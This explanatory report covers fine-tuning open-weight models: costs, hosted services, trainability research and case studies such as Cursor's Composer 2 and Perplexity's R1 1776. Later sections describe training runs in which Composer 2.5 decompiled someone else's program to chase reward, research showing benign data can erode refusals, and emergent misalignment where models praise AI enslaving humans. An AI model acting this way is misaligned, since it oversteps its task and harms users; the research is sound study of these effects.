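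Mixture-of-experts models also complicate LoRA. Thinking Machines gave every expert its own small adapter, which works, but the training software then has to handle thousands of separate adapters, each of which processes only some of the tokens. General-purpose software often does not support this for a given new model.

### An attempt with public tools

In March 2026 the AI company Workshop Labs published an account of trying to train Kimi K2 Thinking with publicly available software. Its machine should have had enough memory for this. The machine's eight H200s had 1,128 gigabytes in total and the model takes up 594, which left nearly half for the adapter and the intermediate results.

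The team had to find and work round a series of faults in the public software before the model would train. It then trained at 364 tokens per second. Workshop Labs calculated that the training cost 6 to 9 times as much as a hosted service would have charged. The adapter did not cover the experts, which hold most of the model's weights, so they stayed untrained. Given what Thinking Machines found about leaving out those layers, the company was probably paying more for a worse result.

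At 364 tokens per second, the eight chips training Kimi K2 Thinking get through about 1.3 million tokens an hour. Tim Huynh of Beam, a company that rents out chips, estimates in *Tinker Model Pricing* (2026) that a single older A100 chip can process 14 million tokens an hour when training an 8-billion-weight model with LoRA. Kimi K2 Thinking uses four times as many weights per token, so it should be slower, but not so slow that eight newer chips reach only a tenth of the speed. Most of the difference must come from software that moves data between the chips badly or leaves them idle.

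Workshop Labs then wrote its own training code. In a Hacker News discussion of the work, started by addiefoote8, one member of the team called the public software for large models "pretty abysmal", and another said the new code was 50 times faster. The company planned to publish the code within a week or two, but first wanted to check whether cheap training on small clusters would make it much easier to build biological weapons. It expected the answer to be no. The company still treated faster training software as a possible hazard in its own right, even though the weights had been public for months.

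Public tools appear to have improved since then. NVIDIA offers its open-source NeMo Framework for fine-tuning the later Kimi K2.5. Moonshot AI released some of its infrastructure with Kimi K3, including a library for communication between experts, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. For smaller models, Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for reproducing the Thinking Machines results with a free library. It is much less certain that someone outside a specialist company could now train all of Kimi K3's experts without weeks of debugging.

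### Hosted fine-tuning

With hosted fine-tuning, a company does this work for the modifier. The best-known service for open-weight models is Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched in October 2025. The customer writes a training program and runs it on an ordinary computer. The program instructs the company's servers to process examples, update the adapter and return answers from the updated model. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* explains that the company handles scheduling and hardware failures, and that LoRA lets many customers' jobs share the same chips.

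Tinker's customers choose the data, the measure of error and the order of the steps, which gives them much more control than just uploading a file. They can't do full fine-tuning, because Tinker only trains adapters, with a default rank of 32. According to Huynh, a customer can download the finished adapter, or the whole model with the adapter merged in, and run it anywhere. The training program is harder to move because it relies on Tinker's own commands.

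Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed these rates in mid-November 2026. The last column gives the cost of 50 million training tokens, which Huynh equates to roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examples, each used a few times in training.

| Model | Weights | Weights used per token | Price per million training tokens | 50 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.44 | $22 |
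| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5 billion | $0.74 | $37 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | $4.84 | $242 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | $14.58 | $729 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $1,600 |

Tinker prices mixture-of-experts models by the number of weights they use for each token, so gpt-oss-120b costs less than twice as much as a model a fifteenth of its size. Long inputs cost extra. The listed price for Kimi K2.6 is for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, and the version that takes 128,000 costs $15.40 per million tokens. Reinforcement learning costs more than the table suggests, because the customer also pays for every answer the model generates during training, at $25 per million tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

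Other hosting companies offer similar services. In July 2026, Fireworks announced a private preview of LoRA training for Kimi K3, open to customers who request access. Its *Make Kimi K3 Yours* puts a small reinforcement learning run at about $65. Fireworks has also offered a private preview of training for all the weights of Kimi K2.5.

For small models, a skilled modifier can pay less by renting a chip. Huynh calculates that the $22 job on Qwen3-8B would cost about $4.55 in rented A100 time. Beam rents out chips, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. The figure also assumes that the chip is always busy and that the code already works. Huynh estimates that renting is cheaper only if the modifier keeps the chip busy at least 40% to 50% of the time, which people who are still experimenting rarely manage.

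With hosting, customers don't need to know about chips and networks, but they still have to decide which examples to collect and judge whether the derivative is any good. They can also get the settings wrong. Thinking Machines says that people moving to LoRA often keep the learning rate they used for full fine-tuning, which is about ten times too low, and conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

### The host as gatekeeper

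A host decides who gets an account, which models to offer and what kind of training to allow. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* presents this control as an advantage, because a provider can "monitor usage, maintain guardrails, and revoke access" while customers still get most of the benefits of openness. The company proposes making a new model available for hosted fine-tuning before its developer publishes the weights.

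In November 2026, Thinking Machines offered its own model, Inkling 2 Small, for fine-tuning on Tinker while the weights were still closed (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). It planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety tests. Until then, customers could train the model and use the result on the company's servers, but they could not download it. If the tests had gone badly, Thinking Machines could have shut down every fine-tuned version at once.

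It has no such power over derivatives of a model that is already public. A customer who downloads an adapter for Kimi K2.6 can combine it with the public weights to get a complete derivative that runs without Tinker.

Hosts also withdraw models for ordinary commercial reasons. Thinking Machines opened Tinker to everyone on 12 December 2025 and added Kimi K2 Thinking to its list of models, as it announced in *Tinker*. It retired that model six months later, on 12 June 2026, along with all of Tinker's Llama models. Customers who had downloaded their adapters could keep using them, but anyone who wanted to train one further on new data had to start again on a newer model or attempt what Workshop Labs did.

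The host may itself depend on the model's developer. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same condition for large hosts as Kimi K3. If a host's agreement with Moonshot AI ended, its customers would lose the service even though their own licence allowed the training.

Some modifiers, like the hospital, can't use a host because their records have to stay in the building. A security audit might satisfy others, such as a bank, but Huynh noted in July 2026 that Tinker still had no public audit of the kind that large customers ask for, and that controls over where data is kept were still being built.

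### Three budgets in late 2026

Suppose a hobbyist has $200 and a gaming PC with an RTX 5090, a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Dennis and colleagues trained all the weights of a 3-billion-weight model on one such card. With LoRA and 4-bit weights, a 27-billion-weight model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so it should fit too if the training examples are not very long. On Tinker, the $200 would pay for five runs of 50 million tokens on gpt-oss-120b. Alternatively, it would buy about 6 million training tokens on Kimi K3.1 Pro, enough for four passes over about 1,500 examples of a thousand tokens each. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits, too much to run at home, so the hobbyist would have to keep paying a host to run the trained model.

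A university group might have $10,000 and the use of a server with eight A100 chips. Dennis and colleagues used a machine like this for full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model, and by the eight-byte rule it should have room for models of around 30 billion weights. If the group used a host instead, the money would cover six runs of 50 million tokens on Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a little left for testing. A group that studies post-training itself would rather start from a base model, but Tinker's November list has only two, with 9 and 35 billion weights. The group could also train a trillion-weight model on rented chips, but a doctoral student would have to work on the software for months.

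A company with a million dollars a year can train all the weights of a very large model, either through a host like Fireworks, if it gets access, or on rented chips. Kimi K3 needs 280 chips, which would cost about $61,000 a week at the $1.30 an hour that Beam charges for an A100. The actual cost would probably be higher, because chips linked by a fast network cost more than single ones. The company is more likely to run short of engineers who can keep 280 chips working together than of money. A hospital group with the same budget and the same rule about patient records would have to hire those engineers itself or pick a model that fits on one server.

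## How the weights themselves help or hinder further training

Even with the licence and the chips, the hospital's results depend on how its chosen model responds to training. The two measures of trainability are how much the model improves on the new task and how much it loses of its earlier abilities, which researchers call forgetting.

In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning improved models on their new tasks but cut their scores on general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. Both kinds of ability matter in one of the paper's tests, where the model has to solve a mathematics problem and also obey an extra instruction, such as writing only in lowercase. Losing either ability can ruin the whole answer.

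Fine-tuning on the same examples can also hurt different models in different subjects. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports results for several chat models fine-tuned on LIMO, a small set of worked mathematics problems. Llama 3 8B's score fell by 12.0% on engineering questions and 1.0% on computer science questions, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell by 9.8% and 4.9%.

Gentler training can usually reduce how much a model forgets, but it tends to reduce how much the model learns too, so a single run is weak evidence of how trainable the model is. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore fine-tune each model many times with different settings and plot the least forgetting at each level of learning. The more trainable model forgets less for the same amount of learning.

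Few modifiers can afford to fine-tune several models and compare them, so most pick the model with the best score before training. This is a decent way to predict which model will do best on the task it is trained for. *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared Mistral, OLMo and Phi models on questions about tables, and the model that did best before fine-tuning typically did best after it. But Mistral, which started ahead on one of the main tests, also lost a good deal of its general ability to follow instructions, while the other two did not. The rule is even less reliable for choosing between versions of one model.

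### When more pretraining makes a worse starting point

The Allen Institute for AI developed OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, and published checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points during pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a series of these checkpoints on the same data. They tuned the learning rate separately for each one and kept the version that did best on the trained task.

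Before fine-tuning, the later checkpoints were better on every test. After fine-tuning on a set of assistant conversations, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model responds to instructions, and 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though that name overstates a drop of 2% or 3%.

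The effect also depended on the new task. When the checkpoints were trained to handle images, those from later in pretraining became better at images but lost more of their other abilities. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the loss was large enough that longer pretraining made the final model worse.

### The noise test

The published checkpoints had a flaw as evidence. OLMo's developer lowered the learning rate as pretraining went on, so the later checkpoints differed in more than the amount of text. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and finished every run at the same learning rate. They then changed the weights at random:

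θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, γ²Σ)

Here θ is the full list of weights and θ̃ is the altered list. The noise ε is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Σ matches the noise to the spread the weights had before pretraining, and γ scales the noise. Springer and colleagues measured how much worse each altered model became at predicting ordinary web text.

The same amount of noise added to a model's weights did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained, an effect called progressive sensitivity. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so the model with added noise improves too. Later, the growing damage outweighs the improvement, and the noisy model gets worse even though the original is still getting better. With more noise, this decline starts earlier in pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

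They also worked out why this happens in a toy two-layer network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength σ removes an error of σ², but noise in the newly learned pattern adds an error of about 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network. Learning a pattern therefore reduces the total error only if σ is greater than 2dγ². Late in training only weak patterns are left, and learning them adds more error than it removes.

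Someone modifying a sensitive model can compensate by lowering the learning rate. This was enough in some of the small-scale experiments, but in others the rate that protected the old abilities was too low for the model to learn the new task well.

### Does it apply to larger models?

Springer and colleagues found no overtraining in OLMo's 7-billion-weight model at up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because it was trained on far less text for its size than OLMo-1B. The larger model had about 430 tokens per weight at that point, while OLMo-1B's decline began beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per weight. Meta's Llama 3 8B, at 15 trillion tokens, had about 1,900 per weight. If this ratio determines when overtraining begins, which nobody has shown, a model with a trillion weights would need quadrillions of tokens to reach that point. The problem would then mostly affect small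 models, which are the ones that hobbyists and university groups can afford to train.

Other groups have reproduced parts of the result. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) re-examines overtraining in OLMo-1B and reduces it by moving gradually from pretraining text to the new examples, or by mixing in some pretraining text throughout. A modifier can only approximate the second method, since most developers of open-weight models don't publish their pretraining data. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining can make OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

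Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, confirm that forgetting grows during pretraining in several models of 1 to 3 billion weights, but they blame the falling learning rate more than the amount of text. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, kept a constant learning rate for most of its pretraining, and forgetting jumped when the rate was lowered at the end. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The falling learning rate also doesn't fully explain the small-scale experiments, where every run ended at the same learning rate and longer pretraining still made the models more sensitive.

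*EvoLM* (2025) also cites research that points the other way, including evidence that gains from fine-tuning depend more on a model's size than on how much text it was trained on, though none of this research refutes the finding. The finding is less certain for models with more than 8 billion weights, the largest size fine-tuned in these experiments.

### Pretraining choices that keep a model easy to reshape

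Rofin and colleagues explain forgetting through the shape of the model's error, which can be pictured as a landscape where the weights set the position and the error is the height. Pretraining moves the weights downhill into a valley. The narrower the valley, the more a small step in the wrong direction raises the error. Watts and colleagues estimate forgetting as roughly half the squared distance the weights move, multiplied by how sharply the error curves upward in that direction. This formula usually overestimated forgetting in their tests, so it works better as a rough ceiling than as a prediction.

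Lowering the learning rate during pre-training lets the model settle into a narrower valley of the loss, which improves its score on release but makes it more easily damaged by changes to its weights. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) tested keeping the rate constant to the end. Watts and colleagues used a method that looks, at each step, for the small shift in the weights that would hurt the model most, then trains the model to withstand it. This roughly doubles the computation per step, so for a 1-billion-weight model they used it only in a short final phase.

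Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, changed a simpler setting. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step:

new weight = w′ − ηλw

Here w is the weight before the step, w′ is its value after the usual correction for errors, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and the typical λ of 0.1, each step shrinks a weight by 0.003%. A weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it up.

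Han and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different values of λ and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including medical questions and mathematics. The value that gave the best fine-tuned model was between 0.3 and 1.0, always above the default. In four of the five groups of models, it was also higher than the value that gave the best base model.

| Change to pretraining | Model | As released | After further training |
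| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight decay of 0.3 instead of 0.1 (Han and colleagues) | OLMo-2, 1 billion weights | Slightly worse: error of 2.621 against 2.609 | Better on average across six reasoning tasks |
| Constant learning rate (Yano and colleagues) | Llama-type, 8 billion weights | 0.8 points below the best standard schedule | 1.1 points above the best standard schedule |
| Training against harmful shifts (Watts and colleagues) | OLMo-2, 1 billion weights | 42.9 against 43.2 on a set of benchmarks | 31% less forgetting after mathematics training |

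The differences are small, but in each case the version that looked worse on release was the better one to train further. Watts and colleagues found no improvement after training on music data, and they don't know why. Han and colleagues measured only the gain on the new task, so their experiments don't show whether higher weight decay also reduces forgetting. They suggest that it works partly by tying the model less closely to its pretraining data, which could even increase forgetting. They also warn that for very large models with very long pretraining, a better base model may be more useful than an adaptable one.

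Yano and colleagues recommend that developers release models pretrained at a constant learning rate. A developer that lowers the rate only at the end already has a copy of the model from just before that point, and could publish both versions at almost no cost. But it has little incentive to, because people compare new models by their scores on release.

### Sliding back towards pretraining

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that this makes its effects easy to undo. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end, one for pretraining and one for post-training, with the stiffness of each representing the size of its dataset. The same pull stretches the weaker spring much further. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and post-training ten million, a little further training should disturb the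 post-trained behaviour about 100,000 times as much as the pretrained behaviour. The model would then drift back towards how it behaved before post-training, a tendency they call elasticity.

The first of two tests used copies of Llama models saved at different points during fine-tuning. Later copies were trained on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the two directions use different text, so part of the gap may arise because one set is easier to predict.

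The second test is more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on up to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, such as writing positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained most on the desired behaviour started out best, then got worse fastest before levelling off. The early decline was steeper in larger Qwen models, and steeper in TinyLlama after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2 trillion. This fits with progressive sensitivity, though they explain it differently.

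The spring formula is probably too simple. It describes a model that fits all its datasets at once, while real models learn from them one after another, and the most recent data have an advantage. The formula also implies that pretrained abilities should barely change, but Rofin and colleagues measured some loss of them in every model they fine-tuned.

Elasticity helps a modifier at first and causes trouble later. A developer's conversational habits should be fairly easy to remove, but the hospital's house style is also a shallow, late addition, and a second round of training for another purpose could erode it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this account, finds that the training examples most likely to make a model revert are those furthest from the answers it would have given itself.

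### What the developer chooses to release

Some developers publish only the post-trained model. Microsoft released no base model for Phi-4, citing safety concerns, according to *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025). Lambert, who works on OLMo, points out in *Interconnects*, a newsletter on open models, that Alibaba held back the base versions of Qwen 3's 32-billion-weight model and its large mixture-of-experts model. Lambert says this has "important ramifications for research".

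Tests suggest that post-training can weaken some of a model's abilities. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that base models beat their post-trained versions on school mathematics when the prompt contained no worked examples, by as much as 32.67% for Llama 3 70B. Base models also did better on a test of medical calculations. With worked examples in the prompt, the post-trained models did as well or better on the mathematics. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* found that post-trained models did at least as well as base models in every model family on its test of statistical knowledge. Neither paper trained the two versions further and compared the results, so the claim that a base model is a better starting point still rests on practitioners' judgement.

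There is only indirect evidence on how publishing only low-precision weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2 Thinking, affects further training. Watts and colleagues rounded small models to 4 bits and found that the damage grew with the length of pretraining, much as it did with random noise. But they rounded finished models and did not train them afterwards. Moonshot AI also prepared its model for rounding, which should limit the damage. A proper test would train the same model from its full and its rounded weights and compare what each version gains and loses. Without such a test, the known drawbacks are the detail lost in rounding and awkward training software.

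Of the three, heavy training on another model's outputs has the weakest evidence of an effect on further training. Practitioners suspect, plausibly, that such a model does well on familiar tests but adapts badly, perhaps because text from one model is less varied than text from millions of people. The experiments on overtraining and weight decay can't confirm this or rule it out, because they used models pretrained mainly on web text. To settle the question, researchers could compare two models that differ only in the share of machine-written text in their pretraining.

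### Difficulty by accident and on purpose

OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune as a side effect of an attempt to make a better model, and the difficulty affects everyone who modifies it, whatever they want to teach it. Some developers and researchers deliberately try to build weights that respond badly only to harmful training. They would count it as a failure if harmless training, such as the hospital's, suffered too.

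Unintended difficulty in further training is a poor safeguard because it hinders legitimate users more than malicious ones. The hospital needs a model that learns to write its summaries and can still read laboratory values, so forgetting can ruin the project. Someone training a model to write fraudulent messages can accept that it gets worse at engineering. If Ji and colleagues are right, removing behaviour that post-training added also takes less training than adding something new.

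Withholding a base model for safety reasons falls between the two. Microsoft deliberately withheld Phi-4's base model, but this keeps it from a university group studying post-training as well as from someone looking for a model without refusals. The latter can still try to train the refusals out of the published version, but the university group cannot recover the original base model.

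## What further training lets users control, and what it does not

In March 2026 Anysphere gave its programming tool Cursor a new main model, Composer 2. Anysphere made it by further training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion weights, for one purpose, writing software. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on CursorBench, the company's own test of programming work. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2%. Further training therefore let Anysphere nearly match the strongest models on sale at the time on the work it cared about.

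### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

The Cursor team chose its starting model by testing candidates on how well they predicted the company's own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of changing information. It also considered how much they would cost to run. The team then continued pretraining the model on a large body of text that was mostly code, followed by a short round of supervised fine-tuning on programming tasks.

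To check that this stage was worthwhile, the team tried it on a much smaller Qwen model. They gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy predicted code after continued pretraining, the more reward it earned during reinforcement learning.

For the reinforcement learning, Cursor gave the model programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers' copies would have. Unlike most developers who modify open-weight models, the team updated all the weights rather than training an adapter. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's short account of the project, Rush mentions hundreds of thousands of isolated programming environments, which the company ran on its own platform.

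The gains were largest where the test most resembled the training. Cursor drew CursorBench from its engineers' own sessions, in which people give short, vague instructions (median 390 characters) for large changes (median 181 lines). On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug fixes in public projects, it rose from 65.1% to 73.7% when Cursor ran both models in its own software. But Moonshot AI reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 with its own setup, and the Cursor team describes the two models as similar on this test. All the published results are for programming, so we can't tell from them how much of Kimi K2.5's general ability survived.

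Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the computing effort behind Composer 2 came from the base model, but reports differ on what the total is. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* describes it as a quarter of the final model's training compute. *Cursor's new coding model rides on Kimi K2.5* describes it as a quarter of the pretraining, with fine-tuning and continued training making up the rest. The second version looks like a loose paraphrase of the first, because fine-tuning is not pretraining. The main text of the technical report doesn't break down the compute.

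If the first version is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute on the final model as Moonshot AI used on the base, far more than the $200 jobs that a hobbyist can run. The split doesn't measure how much each company contributed to the model's ability. Kimi K2.5 already had general language and reasoning abilities that Cursor would otherwise have had to develop, and the same amount of compute has different effects when used for next-token prediction than for reinforcement learning.

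Even with this much training, the team did not get exactly the behaviour it wanted. During reinforcement learning, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and using the command line for everything, ignoring its other tools. Cursor added rewards to discourage such habits, and penalties for making to-do lists and leaving items unfinished. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, which Cursor trained by the same recipe, once decompiled a program to reconstruct somebody else's interface. Cursor found this because it was monitoring the training, and a developer without monitoring tools might have seen only a rising score.

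In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot AI said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised partnership. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that Cursor, which SpaceX bought in 2026, told congressional investigators it might move away from Chinese models, which would include Moonshot's. Cursor could use its training data, environments and rewards with another base model, but it would have to repeat the training.

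### What Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators

Those investigators worked for two US House committees, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Their November 2026 report examined three American companies: Anysphere, the rental platform Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash. All three supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. The report ends with proposals for restricting Chinese models.

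Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) reports that Airbnb said proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight models "full flexibility". Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes as fine-tuned, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. This work is similar to writing the hospital's discharge summaries, but at a volume few hospitals would reach.

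DoorDash approved 25 families of Chinese models and deployed them in a "non-trivial" way, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on computing and serving for each. It estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). Control over a model is worth less to users if replacing it takes six months, though the delay seems to come at least as much from the surrounding system as from any training.

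The companies made these statements to defend their choice to lawmakers who disliked it, and none of the statements includes a measurement of how well the adapted models work. Besides flexibility, the companies cited performance, cost and speed, and American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. Still, the case shows that large firms that could easily afford hosted models chose to train their own versions of open ones and deployed them for customers.

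### Teaching a model Basque

Fewer than a million people speak Basque, and general models learn little of it because little of the internet is written in it. In *Latxa*, Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion weights, on 4.3 million Basque documents, or 4.2 billion tokens. The Basque text was about 0.2% the size of the 2 trillion tokens Meta had used to pretrain Llama 2.

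They also had to build much of the testing themselves, including 5,169 questions from official language exams and 16,774 from public service examinations. Latxa beat every earlier open model they compared by a large margin. It was competitive with GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best hosted models, in language proficiency, but behind it in reading comprehension and on questions that require a lot of knowledge. This makes sense because a few billion tokens can teach a model to write good Basque but contain only a small part of what people might ask about in it.

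No hosted developer had much commercial reason to do this work. It needed the weights, and Basque speakers who could judge the result.

### Removing censorship from DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 avoided many subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes a test by the project SpeechMap in which R1 gave complete answers to 30% of 50 such questions asked in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from, gave complete answers to 52%.

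The American search company Perplexity trained R1 further to remove Chinese censorship and published the result as R1 1776. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects, built a system to detect questions about them, and collected 40,000 prompts in several languages that had led to censored answers. The hard part was finding accurate, well-reasoned answers to train on, and Perplexity didn't disclose where it got them. The company judged R1 1776 fully uncensored on its own test of more than 1,000 examples, which people and other models graded. Perplexity's *R1 1776* page also reports that mathematics and reasoning scores stayed level with the original's.

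TechCrunch's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that an outside developer known as xlr8harder gave several models 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, and that R1 1776 refused many of them in Chinese. The developer suspected that the training had not fully carried over between languages, because Chinese text on politics is heavily censored. Claude had translated the requests, and xlr8harder could not check the translations.

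In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) had the model itself list forbidden topics, because a fixed list of questions finds only the refusals that somebody thought to test for. They supplied the opening words of its reasoning, such as a statement that it remembered which topics were forbidden, and let it continue. They then wrote requests about each topic it named and counted the topic as refused if the model turned down at least half of them.

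They applied this to the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. At its original 16-bit precision, it refused none of the ten groups of topics at issue. With the same weights rounded to 8 bits, it refused all ten, and answered a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 with an apology. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service had been running the rounded version. This was not the version Perplexity had evaluated, and the company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. xlr8harder's test came before the fix, so rounding may account for some of those refusals too, if the requests went through Perplexity's service.

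Rager and colleagues didn't establish why rounding brought the censorship back. A plausible reason is that the retraining had changed the weights only a little, and rounding undid part of that change. Anyone who modifies a model should therefore test the exact file that users will get, after rounding and merging, in every language they'll use.

DeepSeek's updated R1, published that May, went in the other direction, giving a complete answer to just one of the 50 questions in Chinese. Perplexity's derivative was unaffected, which is a gain in user control. But anyone who wanted both the new R1's improvements and the open answers would have had to repeat the retraining.

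### Why changing a model is easier than controlling it

All of these modifiers changed what their model did, often by a lot. But users control a model only if it also behaves as they want on requests that nobody tried during training. Modifiers see how the model does on the training examples or rewards and on the tests they run, but the rest of its behaviour can shift without anyone noticing.

### Losing refusals by accident

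In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service, on ordinary sets of instructions and answers with nothing harmful in them. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate was the share of answers that got a 5, meaning they fully carried out the request.

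After training on Alpaca, a widely used general-purpose dataset, Llama 2's rate of harmful responses rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 5.5% to 31.8%. High learning rates and small batches of examples made the increases larger. Both models are long out of date, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the mechanism is not specific to these two models. If post-training is as shallow as Ji and colleagues argue, the refusals a developer trained into a model are among the first things that further training will disturb.

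Later work found that some harmless examples do far more damage than others. *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) searched benign datasets for the examples whose effect on the weights was most like that of harmful ones. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on just 100 of these made it comply with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on 100 randomly chosen benign examples. Many of the damaging examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions. A modifier would have found nothing objectionable in them, so reviewing the data by eye is a poor defence.

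The easiest precaution is to run the same harmful requests before and after training and compare the responses. If refusals have weakened, the person training the model can add examples of good refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues found that this helped but did not fully restore refusals. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends fine-tuning without a safety instruction in the prompt and adding one when the model is in use. This preserved much more of the refusal behaviour than using the same prompt for both training and use.

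How much this matters depends on how the model is used. A hospital whose model only turns records into letters probably loses little if it becomes worse at refusing to explain lock-picking, because nobody will ask it to. Airbnb's assistant answers members of the public 80,000 times a day, and some of them will make requests it should refuse. People who remove refusals on purpose benefit from the results above.

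### When narrow training spreads

Weaker refusals are a fairly predictable side effect, but Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported a much stranger one in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as praising the idea of AI enslaving humans or giving dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

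Control experiments support the result. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the code alone did not cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on what kind of assistant the examples imply, in this case one that secretly sabotages its users. The model trained on insecure code without the class explanation still refused most plainly harmful requests, unlike a model whose refusals have been removed, so a modifier who tested only for refusals would have missed the problem.

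The 20% rate comes from questions chosen because they brought the behaviour out. On a wider set of questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was only about 6%. The effect was also much weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the open-weight model they tried, and that model often became incoherent.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later produced emergent misalignment more cleanly in open-weight models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports instead of code. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and training a rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause it. A small training run on a gaming PC can therefore have this side effect too.

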